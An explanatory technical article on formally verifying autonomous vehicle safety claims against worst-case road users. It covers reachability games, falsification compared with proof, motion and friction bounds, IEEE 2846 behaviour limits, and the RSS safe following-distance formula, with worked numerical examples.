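# Formal verification of autonomous vehicle safety claims against adversarial road users

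## What does it mean to say that another road user can force a hazard?

Formal verification of autonomous vehicle safety claims uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to establish that an automated vehicle cannot end up in a specified kind of danger. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, traces the technique to the checking of digital circuits and computer programs. Other people make verification harder on the road. Some brake for no visible reason, some drift while reading a message, and a few may try to hit someone. Verifiers model all of them as a single opponent that does whatever is worst for the automated vehicle, within limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer.

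Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway, beside a crash barrier. A second car is level with it in the next lane, with 2 m between their sides, and may swerve. The automated vehicle, whose safety is in question, is the *ego vehicle*, and the second car is the *adversary*. The *state* is the position, heading and speed of both cars at one instant. An *action* is how hard a car brakes, accelerates or steers at that instant. *Manoeuvrability bounds* determine which actions are possible, and the *horizon* is the length of time under consideration. A *hazard* is a state that should not occur, in this case contact between the cars. A *safety claim* is a statement that, under specified conditions, the hazard will not occur or the ego vehicle will not cause it.

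To keep the arithmetic easy, let both cars be 5 m long, brake at up to 6 m/s², speed up at up to 2 m/s², accelerate sideways at up to 1 m/s² and react without delay. A full swerve then crosses the 2 m gap in 2 seconds, because ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. Let the horizon be 3 seconds.

### Three questions about one swerve

"Can the adversary force a hazard?" has at least three readings. In what follows, u(·) and d(·) are the actions of the ego vehicle and the adversary over the horizon T, x(t) is the state at time t, and H is the set of hazardous states.

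The *fixed-program question* is whether any adversary sequence leads a particular driving program, π, into a hazard. The program turns what the vehicle has observed so far into its next action.

∃ d(·): x(t) ∈ H for some t ≤ T, with u = π(observations so far)

The *committed-adversary question* drops the program. Is there one adversary sequence, settled in advance, that defeats every response the ego vehicle could make?

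∃ d(·) ∀ u(·): x(t) ∈ H for some t ≤ T

In the *reacting-adversary question* both sides choose as they go. The adversary now has a strategy γ, a rule that turns the ego vehicle's actions into its own:

∃ γ ∀ u(·): x(t) ∈ H for some t ≤ T, with d = γ[u]

The adversary's rule for reacting cannot depend on the ego vehicle's future actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on this kind of game, states the restriction precisely: the adversary cannot respond differently to two sequences of ego actions until they differ. The adversary does see the ego vehicle's current action, which gives it a small advantage. Notation can obscure whether the adversary reacts. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020), which includes experiments where two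 cars start side by side and must swap lanes, defines the unsafe states with "∃ u_H(·), ∀ u_R(·)", where H is the human and R is the robot car. This looks like the committed-adversary question, but u_H is a policy, meaning a rule for reacting, so the paper solves the game in which the adversary reacts.

Suppose the program keeps its car in lane and brakes fully as soon as the adversary drifts towards it. The adversary can still cause a collision by swerving and braking fully at the same time, so that the cars stay level and touch after 2 seconds.

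However, no committed sequence defeats every response. Two seconds of full braking leave the ego vehicle 12 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, and two seconds of full acceleration put it 4 m ahead. These two positions are 16 m apart, so wherever the adversary is by then, at least one of them is 8 m or more away from it, and 5 m is enough to clear a car. The adversary cannot close the distance afterwards, because the ego vehicle is already braking or accelerating as hard as either car can.

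An adversary that reacts can still force a collision. It copies the ego vehicle's braking and acceleration, stays level with it, and makes contact at 2 seconds whatever the ego vehicle does. If the adversary reacts 0.3 seconds late, the cars are at most 3.3 m out of line and still collide. If it reacts half a second late, the ego vehicle can just get clear by braking fully.

Small changes to the scene change the answers. If a free lane 3.75 m wide replaces the barrier, an ego vehicle that moves over at the first sign of drift stays clear for the full 3 seconds. It does not stay clear over a 4-second horizon, because the adversary, still level with it, pins it against the far edge within 3.4 seconds. If the barrier stays but the adversary can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s², the adversary arrives after 1.15 seconds. By then, full braking has set the ego vehicle back by only 4 m, so a plain swerve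 at steady speed forces the hazard whatever the ego vehicle does.

| Scene, 3-second horizon | Some sequence beats the stay-in-lane-and-brake program | One committed sequence beats every response | A reacting adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lane beside the ego vehicle | yes | no | no |
| Barrier beside the ego vehicle | yes | no | yes |
| Barrier, and a sharper swerve by the adversary | yes | yes | yes |

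The pattern in the table holds in general. If a committed sequence defeats every response, a reacting adversary can also win by following it and ignoring what the ego vehicle does. A strategy that wins against every response also wins against any particular program, but neither implication holds in reverse.

In game theory terms, the difference is who moves last. Let J be the smallest clearance between the cars during the horizon, which the ego vehicle tries to maximize and the adversary tries to minimize. With the barrier in place, J is zero if the ego vehicle must commit to its sequence first and positive if the adversary must. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2020) defines these two results as the open-loop lower and upper values. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) notes that different informational advantages also generally give different values when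 players react to each other. For a safety claim, it is prudent to give the adversary the advantage, as Bansal and colleagues do. This requires more computation, since games between reacting players are significantly harder to solve than games between committed ones, according to *Backward-Forward Reachable Set Splitting for State-Constrained Differential Games* (2019).

### Which question a safety claim raises

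A developer may claim that a vehicle running a given software release will not collide as long as other road users stay within stated bounds. That claim is true only if the answer to the fixed-program question is "no". The existence of an escape is not enough, because the program may fail to take it, as in the free-lane scene.

Some claims are about whether an escape is available. Leung and colleagues built a controller that leaves the planner unrestricted until the ego vehicle nears a state with no guaranteed escape, then allows only actions that preserve one. This design relies on an adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle being unable to force a hazard. Showing only that an adversary committed to a fixed sequence of actions cannot force one would be too weak, because that assumes the ego vehicle knows the whole sequence beforehand.

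The committed-adversary question matters most after a crash, when someone claims it was unavoidable. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that Germany's 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act has special provisions for unavoidable damage, so somebody has to determine what was avoidable. Most of the studies of dangerous test scenarios reviewed in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) record a failure without considering whether the vehicle could have avoided it.

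Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay each simulated crash with the adversary's path fixed and a model of a careful, competent driver replacing the software under test. If the model driver avoids the crash, they attribute it to the software. By their main driver model, 7.3% of the crashes from an earlier scenario generator, STRIVE, were avoidable, compared with 88.7% of those from their own generator. The great majority of STRIVE's crashes may therefore provide little evidence about the software under test.

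The replay can misjudge a crash in either direction. The model driver only brakes, so it may fail to avoid a crash that steering might have prevented. The replayed adversary also cannot react. Suppose that, beside the barrier, the ego software accelerates away and the adversary accelerates with it and hits it. In the replay, the model driver brakes and avoids the crash, so the crash is attributed to the software, although a reacting adversary would have braked too. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a cruder test. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some sampled moment beforehand, there was 5 m of room to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop, which its formula puts at 49.6 m for a speed of 25 m/s. With an empty road ahead, every collision beside the barrier would count as avoidable, including those that no program could have prevented.

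Whether a collision occurs is a separate question from whether the ego vehicle caused it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car hemmed in by traffic, which cannot guarantee that none of its neighbours will hit it. The paper therefore replaces the claim that no collision will occur with a weaker one, that the vehicle will never be part of the cause. Its driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), require two cars that come too close sideways to stop moving towards each other. If an adversary keeps closing in beside the barrier, the no-collision claim is false, but the claim about cause still holds, provided the ego vehicle kept to the rules and took any evasive manoeuvre open to it that would not have led to another accident. This weaker claim needs a rule for assigning fault as well as a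 model of how cars move.

### Limits, not motives

The three formulas specify only which actions the other driver may take, not what the driver wants, so "adversary" does not imply malice here. A driver who falls asleep and drifts across at 1 m/s² produces the same d(·) as one who steers across at 1 m/s² in anger, and a proof that covers one covers the other. Leung and colleagues describe their controller as avoiding collision whether the other car acts dangerously "carelessly or with the intent to collide". Bansal and colleagues add that the worst case does not require anyone to react, because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the action the vehicle has chosen.

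The analysis does not account for likelihood. A sleeping driver is unlikely to match the ego vehicle's braking for two seconds, so a "yes" that depends on such matching is more worrying if attacks are a concern than if only carelessness is. Limits on the assumed behaviour of other road users can also be too wide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving becomes impossible for anyone who must allow for the extreme worst case from everybody. Some systems therefore narrow the set of behaviours they consider. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a language model, predicts only legally feasible behaviour by other vehicles. Such a check gives no assurance against a driver who makes an illegal move outside the prediction.

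### Proof and falsification

A *proof* of safety shows that no permitted sequence of adversary actions leads to the hazard. Mehdipour and colleagues define formal verification as showing that all possible executions of a system satisfy its specification. A single *counterexample*, a concrete sequence of actions that ends in the hazard, refutes the claim. *Falsification* is the search for a counterexample without any guarantee of finding one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system stays fixed and a search algorithm varies the disturbances until something fails. The search tries to show that the answer to the fixed-program question is "yes".

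The barrier scene shows why a search that finds no crash proves little. We can divide the 2 seconds before contact into four half-second steps. At each step, the adversary brakes fully, holds its speed or accelerates fully, and either steers towards the ego vehicle or doesn't. That gives 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences. If the ego program stays in its lane and brakes, only twelve of them bring the sides of the cars together. In those twelve, the adversary steers inwards at every step and brakes at the first, with little freedom after that. A search that draws 100 sequences at random has about a 39% chance of missing all twelve, and so of finding no fault in a program that can certainly crash. Better algorithms direct the search towards near misses, but finding no crash still doesn't prove that none is possible. Corso and colleagues claim only that confidence grows with further sampling when no failure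 turns up.

Checking all 1,296 sequences would settle the question only for those sequences, and a real driver can also change course after 0.3 seconds. Proofs over continuous time therefore often use *over-approximation*, which replaces the set of motions available to the adversary with a larger set that is easier to analyze. For instance, the verifier could treat the adversary as occupying, from the start, every place it could reach within 2 seconds. If the ego vehicle's path misses that whole region, no collision is possible, because the region contains everywhere the adversary could be. If the path touches the region, a collision may still be impossible, since the ego vehicle might pass at 0.5 seconds through a spot that the adversary cannot reach before 2 seconds. An over-approximation can therefore raise false alarms but cannot miss a real collision, whereas a concrete counterexample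 always shows a collision that is possible in the model.

Proofs are also limited by their models. Mehdipour and colleagues observe that a proof holds for the real vehicle, as well as its mathematical description, if it accounts for every source of real-world uncertainty, including sensor noise and misclassified road users. Road tests, by contrast, use the real car on the real road, but they cover only the situations that happen to arise, and Zhao and colleagues warn that miles on quiet, familiar highways quickly lose their value as evidence.

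Mileage statistics measure how often harm occurs in the traffic a fleet has met. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles an hour, showing statistically that a vehicle matches this rate takes more than 30 million miles, and showing a rate a thousand times lower takes about 30 billion. Even a million hours without a fatal accident is weak evidence, because a vehicle with the human rate has roughly a 37% chance of achieving that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that any change to the planning software means starting the count again. A fleet could also drive all those miles without meeting a car that swerves and brakes in step with it, and its record would then contain no information about the scene beside the barrier.

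## How do limits on acceleration and steering define the adversary?

The result for the adversary beside the crash barrier depended on its limits, which were round numbers. Anyone making a safety claim about real traffic has to justify such numbers. They also need a model of motion, because a car can accelerate sideways while travelling at 90 km/h but not while parked.

### Points, bicycles and tyres

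The simplest model treats a car as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. After t seconds, the point can be anywhere in a circle of radius ½at² centered on where it would have been at constant velocity. The circle is easy to compute, but the model ignores how wheels restrict a car's motion, so it allows a parked car to slide sideways into the next lane.

The *kinematic bicycle model* rules that out. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that both roll exactly where they point. For speed v, steering angle δ and wheelbase L (the distance between the axles):

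turn rate = v tan δ / L

turning radius = L / tan δ

sideways acceleration = v² tan δ / L

A parked car cannot turn because its speed is zero. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) used a bicycle model to compute the region that a real car could occupy, checked at each time step whether the car was inside it, and found the predictions accurate.

At higher speeds the bicycle model needs help. Suppose the wheelbase is 2.7 m and the front wheels can turn 35°. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), full steering would give a sideways acceleration of 104 m/s², more than ten times gravity. Real tyres slide long before that. Their grip limits braking and cornering together:

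√(a_along² + a_across²) ≤ μg

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 m/s². *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) applies essentially the same rule to each axle. The more force the tyres use for braking or accelerating, the less is left for turning.

With μ = 0.8, a reasonable value for a dry road, the total acceleration cannot exceed 7.85 m/s². At 20 m/s the car reaches this limit with only 3° of steering, since tan δ = 7.85 × 2.7 / 20² = 0.053, so friction is the binding limit and the other 32° of steering are of no use to the adversary. At 3 m/s, the full 35° gives a turning radius of 3.9 m and a sideways acceleration of 2.3 m/s², so the steering lock is the binding limit and the tyres have grip to spare. The binding limit changes from steering to friction at 5.5 m/s, about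 20 km/h.

At the friction limit, a car can shift up to ½ × 7.85 × 1² = 3.9 m sideways in one second, about the width of a lane. This is an upper bound because it assumes full acceleration straight across the road for the whole second, whereas the driver has to turn the wheel first. Sahin and colleagues limit the steering rate of their vehicle to 0.6 radians (34°) per second, so the front wheels take almost a tenth of a second to reach 3°, which cuts the shift to about 3.6 m. The tyres then take a moment to build up force, and the body of the car takes a moment to rotate. Braking also uses grip, so a car that brakes at 6 m/s² has only 5.1 m/s² left for turning and shifts at most 2.5 m. A car that must end the second parallel to the lane, as in a proper lane change, spends half the time straightening up and shifts only 2 m, but an adversary doesn't have to straighten up.

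A verifier can still use the 3.9 m figure as an over-approximation. It can use a model that limits braking and cornering separately in the same way, although at μ = 0.8 ignoring their shared grip allows the adversary a combined acceleration of 11.1 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver.

Because friction is uncertain, a careful verifier would assume good grip for the adversary and poor grip for the ego vehicle, even on the same road. Overestimating the adversary's grip is harmless to a proof, but overestimating the ego vehicle's grip is dangerous because the proof may then rely on an escape the car cannot make. Sahin and colleagues warn that a safe set computed for optimistic friction can include states from which a car on a slippery road cannot recover. Friction can also exceed 0.8. In tests with a professional driver and an automated racing controller, their full-size car reached 0.99 g,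 or 9.7 m/s², at the 99th percentile. An adversary with that much grip could shift 4.9 m in a second.

Simulated adversaries tend to have simpler limits. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) searches for a path that makes one car hit the automated vehicle, subject to caps on speed, total acceleration and change of heading per time step. The acceleration cap stands in for the friction limit and the heading cap for the steering lock, though a real car's lock allows less turning per second at lower speeds, while the heading cap is the same at every speed. Among the paths that satisfy the caps, the search favours those whose acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are most common in human driving. This makes the crashes more realistic, but it also makes the search less likely to find unusual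 manoeuvres that the caps permit.

### Law and "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Physics gives the widest defensible bounds. Traffic law gives narrower ones, such as a speed limit or a ban on crossing a solid line, and a proof can assume that other drivers obey them, as *SanDRA* does. Regulations occasionally supply a number, and a presentation by IEEE (2022), the engineering standards body, cites two. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that cars in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The German limit is high, since braking that hard requires a friction coefficient above 1. The UN figure describes the automated vehicle's own braking, so it is weak evidence of how hard other vehicles brake.

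IEEE's standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, concerns what behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". According to the presentation, human drivers already think this way, since they do not expect the car ahead to brake as hard as it theoretically could, or a pedestrian on the pavement to leap into the road.

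The standard describes common scenes and lists which quantities a developer must bound in each. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, set them out with symbols and units:

| Quantity for the other road user | Type of bound | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, along and across the road | maximum | A pedestrian runs across |
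| Acceleration, along and across the road | maximum | A car behind speeds up, or a neighbour swerves |
| Braking along the road | maximum | The car ahead stops suddenly |
| Braking along the road | minimum | The car behind brakes too gently |
| Slowing of sideways movement | minimum | A neighbour drifts over and corrects too weakly |
| Heading, and how fast it changes | maximum | A cyclist turns across the ego vehicle's path |
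| Wandering within the lane | maximum | A truck weaves |
| Response time | maximum | A driver notices the danger late |

Only some of these limits apply in any one scene. For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the only one needed is a maximum on its braking. The minimums, which are easy to forget, are needed because a driver can also create danger by doing too little, such as braking too gently behind a stopping car. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), a study of what happens when a remotely driven car loses its connection and stops, notes that earlier work put emergency braking at 6.0 to 6.5 m/s², but that one cannot assume every driver behind will brake that hard, or brake at all.

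The standard leaves the numerical values open, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose them. The 2022 edition is still current, together with an amendment, 2846a-2025, that adds lane changes and further types of road user. As of May 2026, IEEE was selling the approved draft of the amendment and planned to issue the final version that summer (IEEE, 2026). The amendment matters for the barrier scene because the original edition's scene for vehicles travelling side by side keeps the neighbour on a path that does not cross the ego vehicle's, which excludes the swerve. The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend only as occasional observers. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE says that complying with it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

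### How often drivers exceed the bounds

The phrase "a measurable rate of occurrence" doesn't specify a rate. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose choosing one and then finding the bound that real traffic exceeds at that rate. They used 63 hours of recordings from a car that 20 experienced drivers drove around a 50 km route. The car's sensors captured 1,300 occasions on which a vehicle ahead slowed down, or 20.6 an hour. For a bound that drivers exceed once in ten hours, 99.51% of those events must fall within it.

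The bound was estimated twice, first by fitting a smooth distribution to all the events and then by fitting a curve to only the hardest 10%.

| How often a car ahead exceeds the bound | Bound from all events | Bound from the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| Once in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

The two estimates for once in 100 hours are far apart, as might be expected from only 63 hours of data. They are also averages over each braking event. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that speed falls along a sine-shaped curve, which makes peak deceleration about 1.57 times the average, so an average of 5.41 m/s² implies a peak of 8.5 m/s². A verifier who used the average as a cap on braking at every instant would exclude events that are foreseeable under the method. Cut-ins are just as sensitive to the chosen rate. When the threshold moved from once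 in ten hours to once in a hundred, the smallest foreseeable gap in front of the ego vehicle shrank from 3.1 m to 0.9 m.

Certad and colleagues used a simpler method, taking the largest value in their data for each of the standard's quantities. In almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, the hardest braking by any of the 328 vehicles driving ahead of another car was 2.01 m/s². More data could raise this maximum but not lower it. A car that brakes at 2.01 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 48 m to stop, while one that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 16 m. If a following vehicle's safe distance were based on the campus figure, the car ahead could therefore stop in 32 m less than calculated.

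Legal limits are no better as bounds on the adversary, because drivers often break them. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) used Waymo data to measure how closely drivers in six American cities followed two rules. Slightly more than half always kept a three-second gap, and about a fifth had an average score below 0.75, the score for a steady gap of 2.25 seconds. Excluding vehicles in slow traffic, drivers kept to the speed limit more than 60% of the time. Almost nobody averaged below 0.75 on the speed score, which is the limit divided by the actual speed. The paper equates a score of 0.75 with 25% over the limit, but the formula gives 33%, or 67 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The scores average each driver's behaviour over a scene, so they smooth out the brief extremes that an adversary would use.

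The measured rate of violations depends as much on how a violation is defined as on how people drive. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that German drivers lacked a safe distance about 8% of the time, and that roughly one lane change in four, in both German and Chinese data, left too little room for the car behind. An earlier study had found far fewer safe-distance violations. The difference comes from the allowance for reaction time, which the 2020 paper set at one second.

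### Pedestrians and cyclists

A person on foot can stop or turn within a step, so the natural model is a point with a maximum speed, v_max. After t seconds, the pedestrian is somewhere in a circle of radius v_max × t around the starting point. Choosing v_max is difficult because reported speeds vary widely. The literature that IEEE reviewed gives speeds of up to 1.8 m/s for walking and up to 4.0 m/s for jogging in the laboratory. It also reports one jaywalker at 4.6 m/s and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

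A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 2.3 seconds to stop. In that time a walker covers 4.2 m and the sprinter 29 m. If the ego vehicle had to assume that any pedestrian might sprint, it could hardly drive in a town. Even assuming walking speed is demanding, because a pedestrian 2 m from the lane can reach it in 1.1 seconds, and the car can stop in that time only from below 24 km/h, even ignoring its reaction time.

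One response is to learn smaller regions from data. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) did this with recordings from a large intersection in Tianjin, computing a separate region for each type of behaviour. It scores each region by how often it contains the pedestrian's actual future position. A region with a high score is useful for prediction, but a safety proof requires a region that always contains the pedestrian.

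Cyclists have momentum, so the region they can reach is long and narrow. Certad and colleagues recorded speeds of up to 13.1 m/s and sideways accelerations of up to 1.78 m/s² among cyclists crossing the road on the Aachen campus. Over two seconds, those values allow 26 m of travel forwards but only 3.6 m to the side. The small sample of cyclists riding beside a car gave an odd result. Their largest sideways speed in 73 cases was zero, although the same table lists a sideways acceleration of 0.42 m/s². A proof that assumed zero sideways speed would not cover a cyclist who steers round a pothole.

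### Bounds that depend on the situation

A single fixed limit has to allow the hardest acceleration and steering that drivers ever use, even in situations where they wouldn't use them. People accelerate hard on an empty road, but rarely when another car is moving into the space in front of them. In the notation of the three questions, a fixed limit requires every action d(t) to come from one set D. The alternative is a set D(x) that changes with the state x.

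Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, built a method that learns limits on the other driver's behavior while testing a particular driving program. It starts by allowing the other driver any physically possible action. A falsification tool, S-TaLiRo, then looks for sequences of actions that make the program fail. The method splits these failures into pairs of states and actions, which it labels as negative examples. Pairs from real driving are the positive examples. A classifier (a support vector machine) draws a boundary that keeps every positive example inside and excludes as many of the negative ones as it can. S-TaLiRo searches again within the new boundary, and the cycle repeats until it finds no more failures.

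In the main example, an automated car moves into the lane of a human-driven car behind it. The claim is that the automated car will never collide, will stay within the two lanes and will finish the lane change within a set time. The human driver can only speed up or slow down, so D(x) is a maximum acceleration that varies with the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and the automated car's heading. The positive examples came from a large American database of everyday driving.

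With physical limits alone, the falsifier always found a failure in which the human car accelerated and blocked the lane change. After four rounds of learning, it could no longer find one. Suppose, for illustration, that the human car is 10 m behind, both cars travel at the same speed, and the lane change takes 4 seconds. If the human car may accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout, it can gain 16 m and close the gap. If drivers in that position never exceed 0.5 m/s², it gains at most 4 m, and the lane change succeeds. A fixed bound could not be as low as 0.5 m/s², because the same drivers exceed it whenever the road ahead is clear. A bound that depends on the automated car's position and movement can be low where the lane change requires it and high elsewhere.

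When Chen and colleagues removed collision avoidance from the program, the falsifier found a crash, so the learned bound was not so tight that any program would pass. They also tried the method on two simulated robots that had to stay within range of each other. They knew that the second robot reversed its direction of spiralling at a certain line, and the method located that line almost exactly.

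However, "verified" here means that a sampling tool stopped finding counterexamples, which is weaker than a proof. The bound itself comes with a statistical guarantee. If a classifier with a single boundary has p features and N independent positive examples, the probability that it wrongly excludes more than a fraction ε of new behaviour is at most

Σ (from j = 0 to p + 2) of C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ

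With ten features and 2,500 examples, for instance, there is at most a 0.3% chance that the bound misses more than 1% of new behaviour. But snapshots from the same drive are not independent, and 1% is a lot when a car takes several snapshots a second. The guarantee also applies only to behaviour from the same source as the data. It does not cover drivers who treat automated cars differently from other cars, let alone an attacker.

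A subtler problem is that the negative examples are the actions that would make this program fail, and nobody has shown that drivers never take them. So where the recordings are sparse, the method tends to set the boundary to exclude those actions. This makes the learned bound most useful as a precise statement of what the program assumes about other drivers, which someone can check against new data.

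*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) suggests learning similar restrictions for both cars, so that the bounds reflect each car's share of responsibility for avoiding a collision. *SafeCast* (2025) adapts its limits by inferring from recorded paths how hard surrounding vehicles can accelerate and brake. Inferring limits this way has a weakness as a basis for proof, because a driver who has braked gently so far may still be able to brake hard.

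### Too loose or too tight

Suppose the ego vehicle overtakes a car at a relative speed of 5 m/s, with 2 m between their sides. Both are 5 m long, so they are at least partly side by side for 2 seconds. Whether the car can hit the ego vehicle depends on how far it can move sideways in that time.

| Limit on the other car's sideways movement | Largest shift in 2 seconds |
|---|---|
| Tyre grip, μ = 0.8 | 15.7 m |
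| 3 m/s² | 6 m |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Campus recordings: 1.18 m/s², and never faster than 0.31 m/s | 0.6 m |

If only the physical limit constrained the adversary, the ego vehicle could not overtake anyone from an adjacent lane. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that, in car-following, assuming the car in front may brake like a race car is safe but not very useful, and would make traffic worse. The problem grows with the time horizon because the adversary's possible shift in position increases with the square of the time. *Act Natural! Projecting Autonomous System Trajectories Into Naturalistic Behavior Sets* (2024) gives this rapid growth as a reason to estimate regions from human data instead of using strict over-approximations.

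With the campus limits, overtaking is provably safe with more than a metre to spare. But an ordinary lane change, 3.75 m in 5 seconds, averages 0.75 m/s sideways, more than twice the assumed maximum. The proof would be valid but would not cover the most common way for a neighbouring vehicle to enter the ego vehicle's path. The limits were never suitable for proving overtaking safe, because they come from a scene in which every car was oncoming and the two paths never cross.

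Between these extremes, the choice is a matter of degree. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) measured how a region built from recorded driving shrinks as one discards the more unusual paths. After the first 20%, which included the outliers, the region shrank almost in proportion to the data discarded, so there was no natural point past which it could be tightened without excluding more of the recorded driving.

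A better way to choose the bounds is to estimate how often drivers will exceed them. If a proof shows that no collision is possible while other drivers stay within the bounds, and its model of the cars is right, then collisions cannot be more frequent than violations of the bounds. A bound that drivers exceed once in 100 hours allows up to 10,000 collisions per million hours of driving. Most violations would end harmlessly, but the proof does not establish how many. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so a safety claim that rests on the proof alone needs bounds that drivers exceed much less often.

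De Gelder and Op den Camp fitted a curve to the hardest 10% of braking events, which gives an average deceleration of about 9 m/s² when extended to once in a million hours. This is an extreme extrapolation from 130 events, but the result exceeds the 7.85 m/s² that tyres can manage at μ = 0.8. Recorded driving may therefore not justify a bound much tighter than the physical limit at the rates that matter for fatal accidents, and recordings of ordinary driving justify no tighter bound for someone who is trying to cause a crash.

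## How much distance protects against a car ahead that brakes suddenly?

Once a developer has chosen limits for other drivers, the simplest claim to prove concerns two cars in a single lane. The adversary drives in front and can only brake or speed up. The ego vehicle follows and must keep a gap large enough to avoid a collision however the adversary brakes within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a formula for this gap as part of RSS, their set of driving rules. Other researchers have checked that formula, or similar ones, with theorem provers, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows logically.

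### From two stopping distances to one gap

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). A lead car that travels at v_lead and brakes at its assumed limit, b_lead, therefore covers v_lead²/(2b_lead) before it stops.

The ego vehicle needs more room because it does not brake at once. During its response time, ρ, it might even be accelerating, at up to a_ego. By the end of that time it may have covered v_ego ρ + ½ a_ego ρ² and reached a speed of v_ego + a_ego ρ. From then on it brakes at b_ego or harder. The smallest safe gap, from bumper to bumper, is the difference between the two stopping distances:

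d_min = v_ego ρ + ½ a_ego ρ² + (v_ego + a_ego ρ)² / (2b_ego) − v_lead² / (2b_lead)

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Here b_lead is the hardest braking the adversary can achieve, and b_ego is the weakest braking the ego vehicle is guaranteed to apply.

Comparing the cars' stopping positions is enough only if b_ego is smaller than b_lead. Once the cars have equal speeds, the lead car then slows down faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Braking late or gently would only put the lead car further ahead. Its best sequence is therefore to brake fully at once, whatever the ego vehicle does, so an adversary that reacts has no advantage over a committed one, unlike in the crash barrier case.

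Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The ego vehicle responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². While responding, the ego vehicle covers 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s, and it needs another 124 m to stop. The lead car stops in 56.25 m. The gap must therefore be 83.2 m, or 2.8 seconds of driving. Changing one figure at a time gives:

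| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2 m |
| Lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 94.4 m |
| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 111.4 m |
| Ego vehicle guarantees 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 41.8 m |
| Lead car stops instantly | 139.4 m |

The last row gives the distance needed if the car ahead were already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say requiring this much distance would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

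Suppose the ego vehicle keeps 83.2 m while the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the rate that German rules let an automated vehicle assume. The lead car stops in 45 m, 11.25 m less than the rule allowed for. If the ego vehicle accelerates during its response and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as the rule permits, it hits the stationary car after 6 seconds at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). The theorem still holds, because it guarantees safety only if the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want regulators to set the figures, since a following car cannot detect how good the lead car's brakes are.

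A false premise can also go unnoticed if no crash follows. The ego vehicle still avoids the lead car if it merely holds its speed during the response, stopping about 0.7 m short, or if it brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

### A proof for every speed

A proof must cover every pair of speeds, not just the pair in the example, and long drives in which the lead car brakes, recovers and brakes again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction over time. While the gap is safe, the ego vehicle drives freely. When the gap becomes unsafe, the vehicle has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at b_ego or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. A collision can happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the response prevents a collision from that point on, so each stretch of driving ends safely and the next one starts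 from a safe state.

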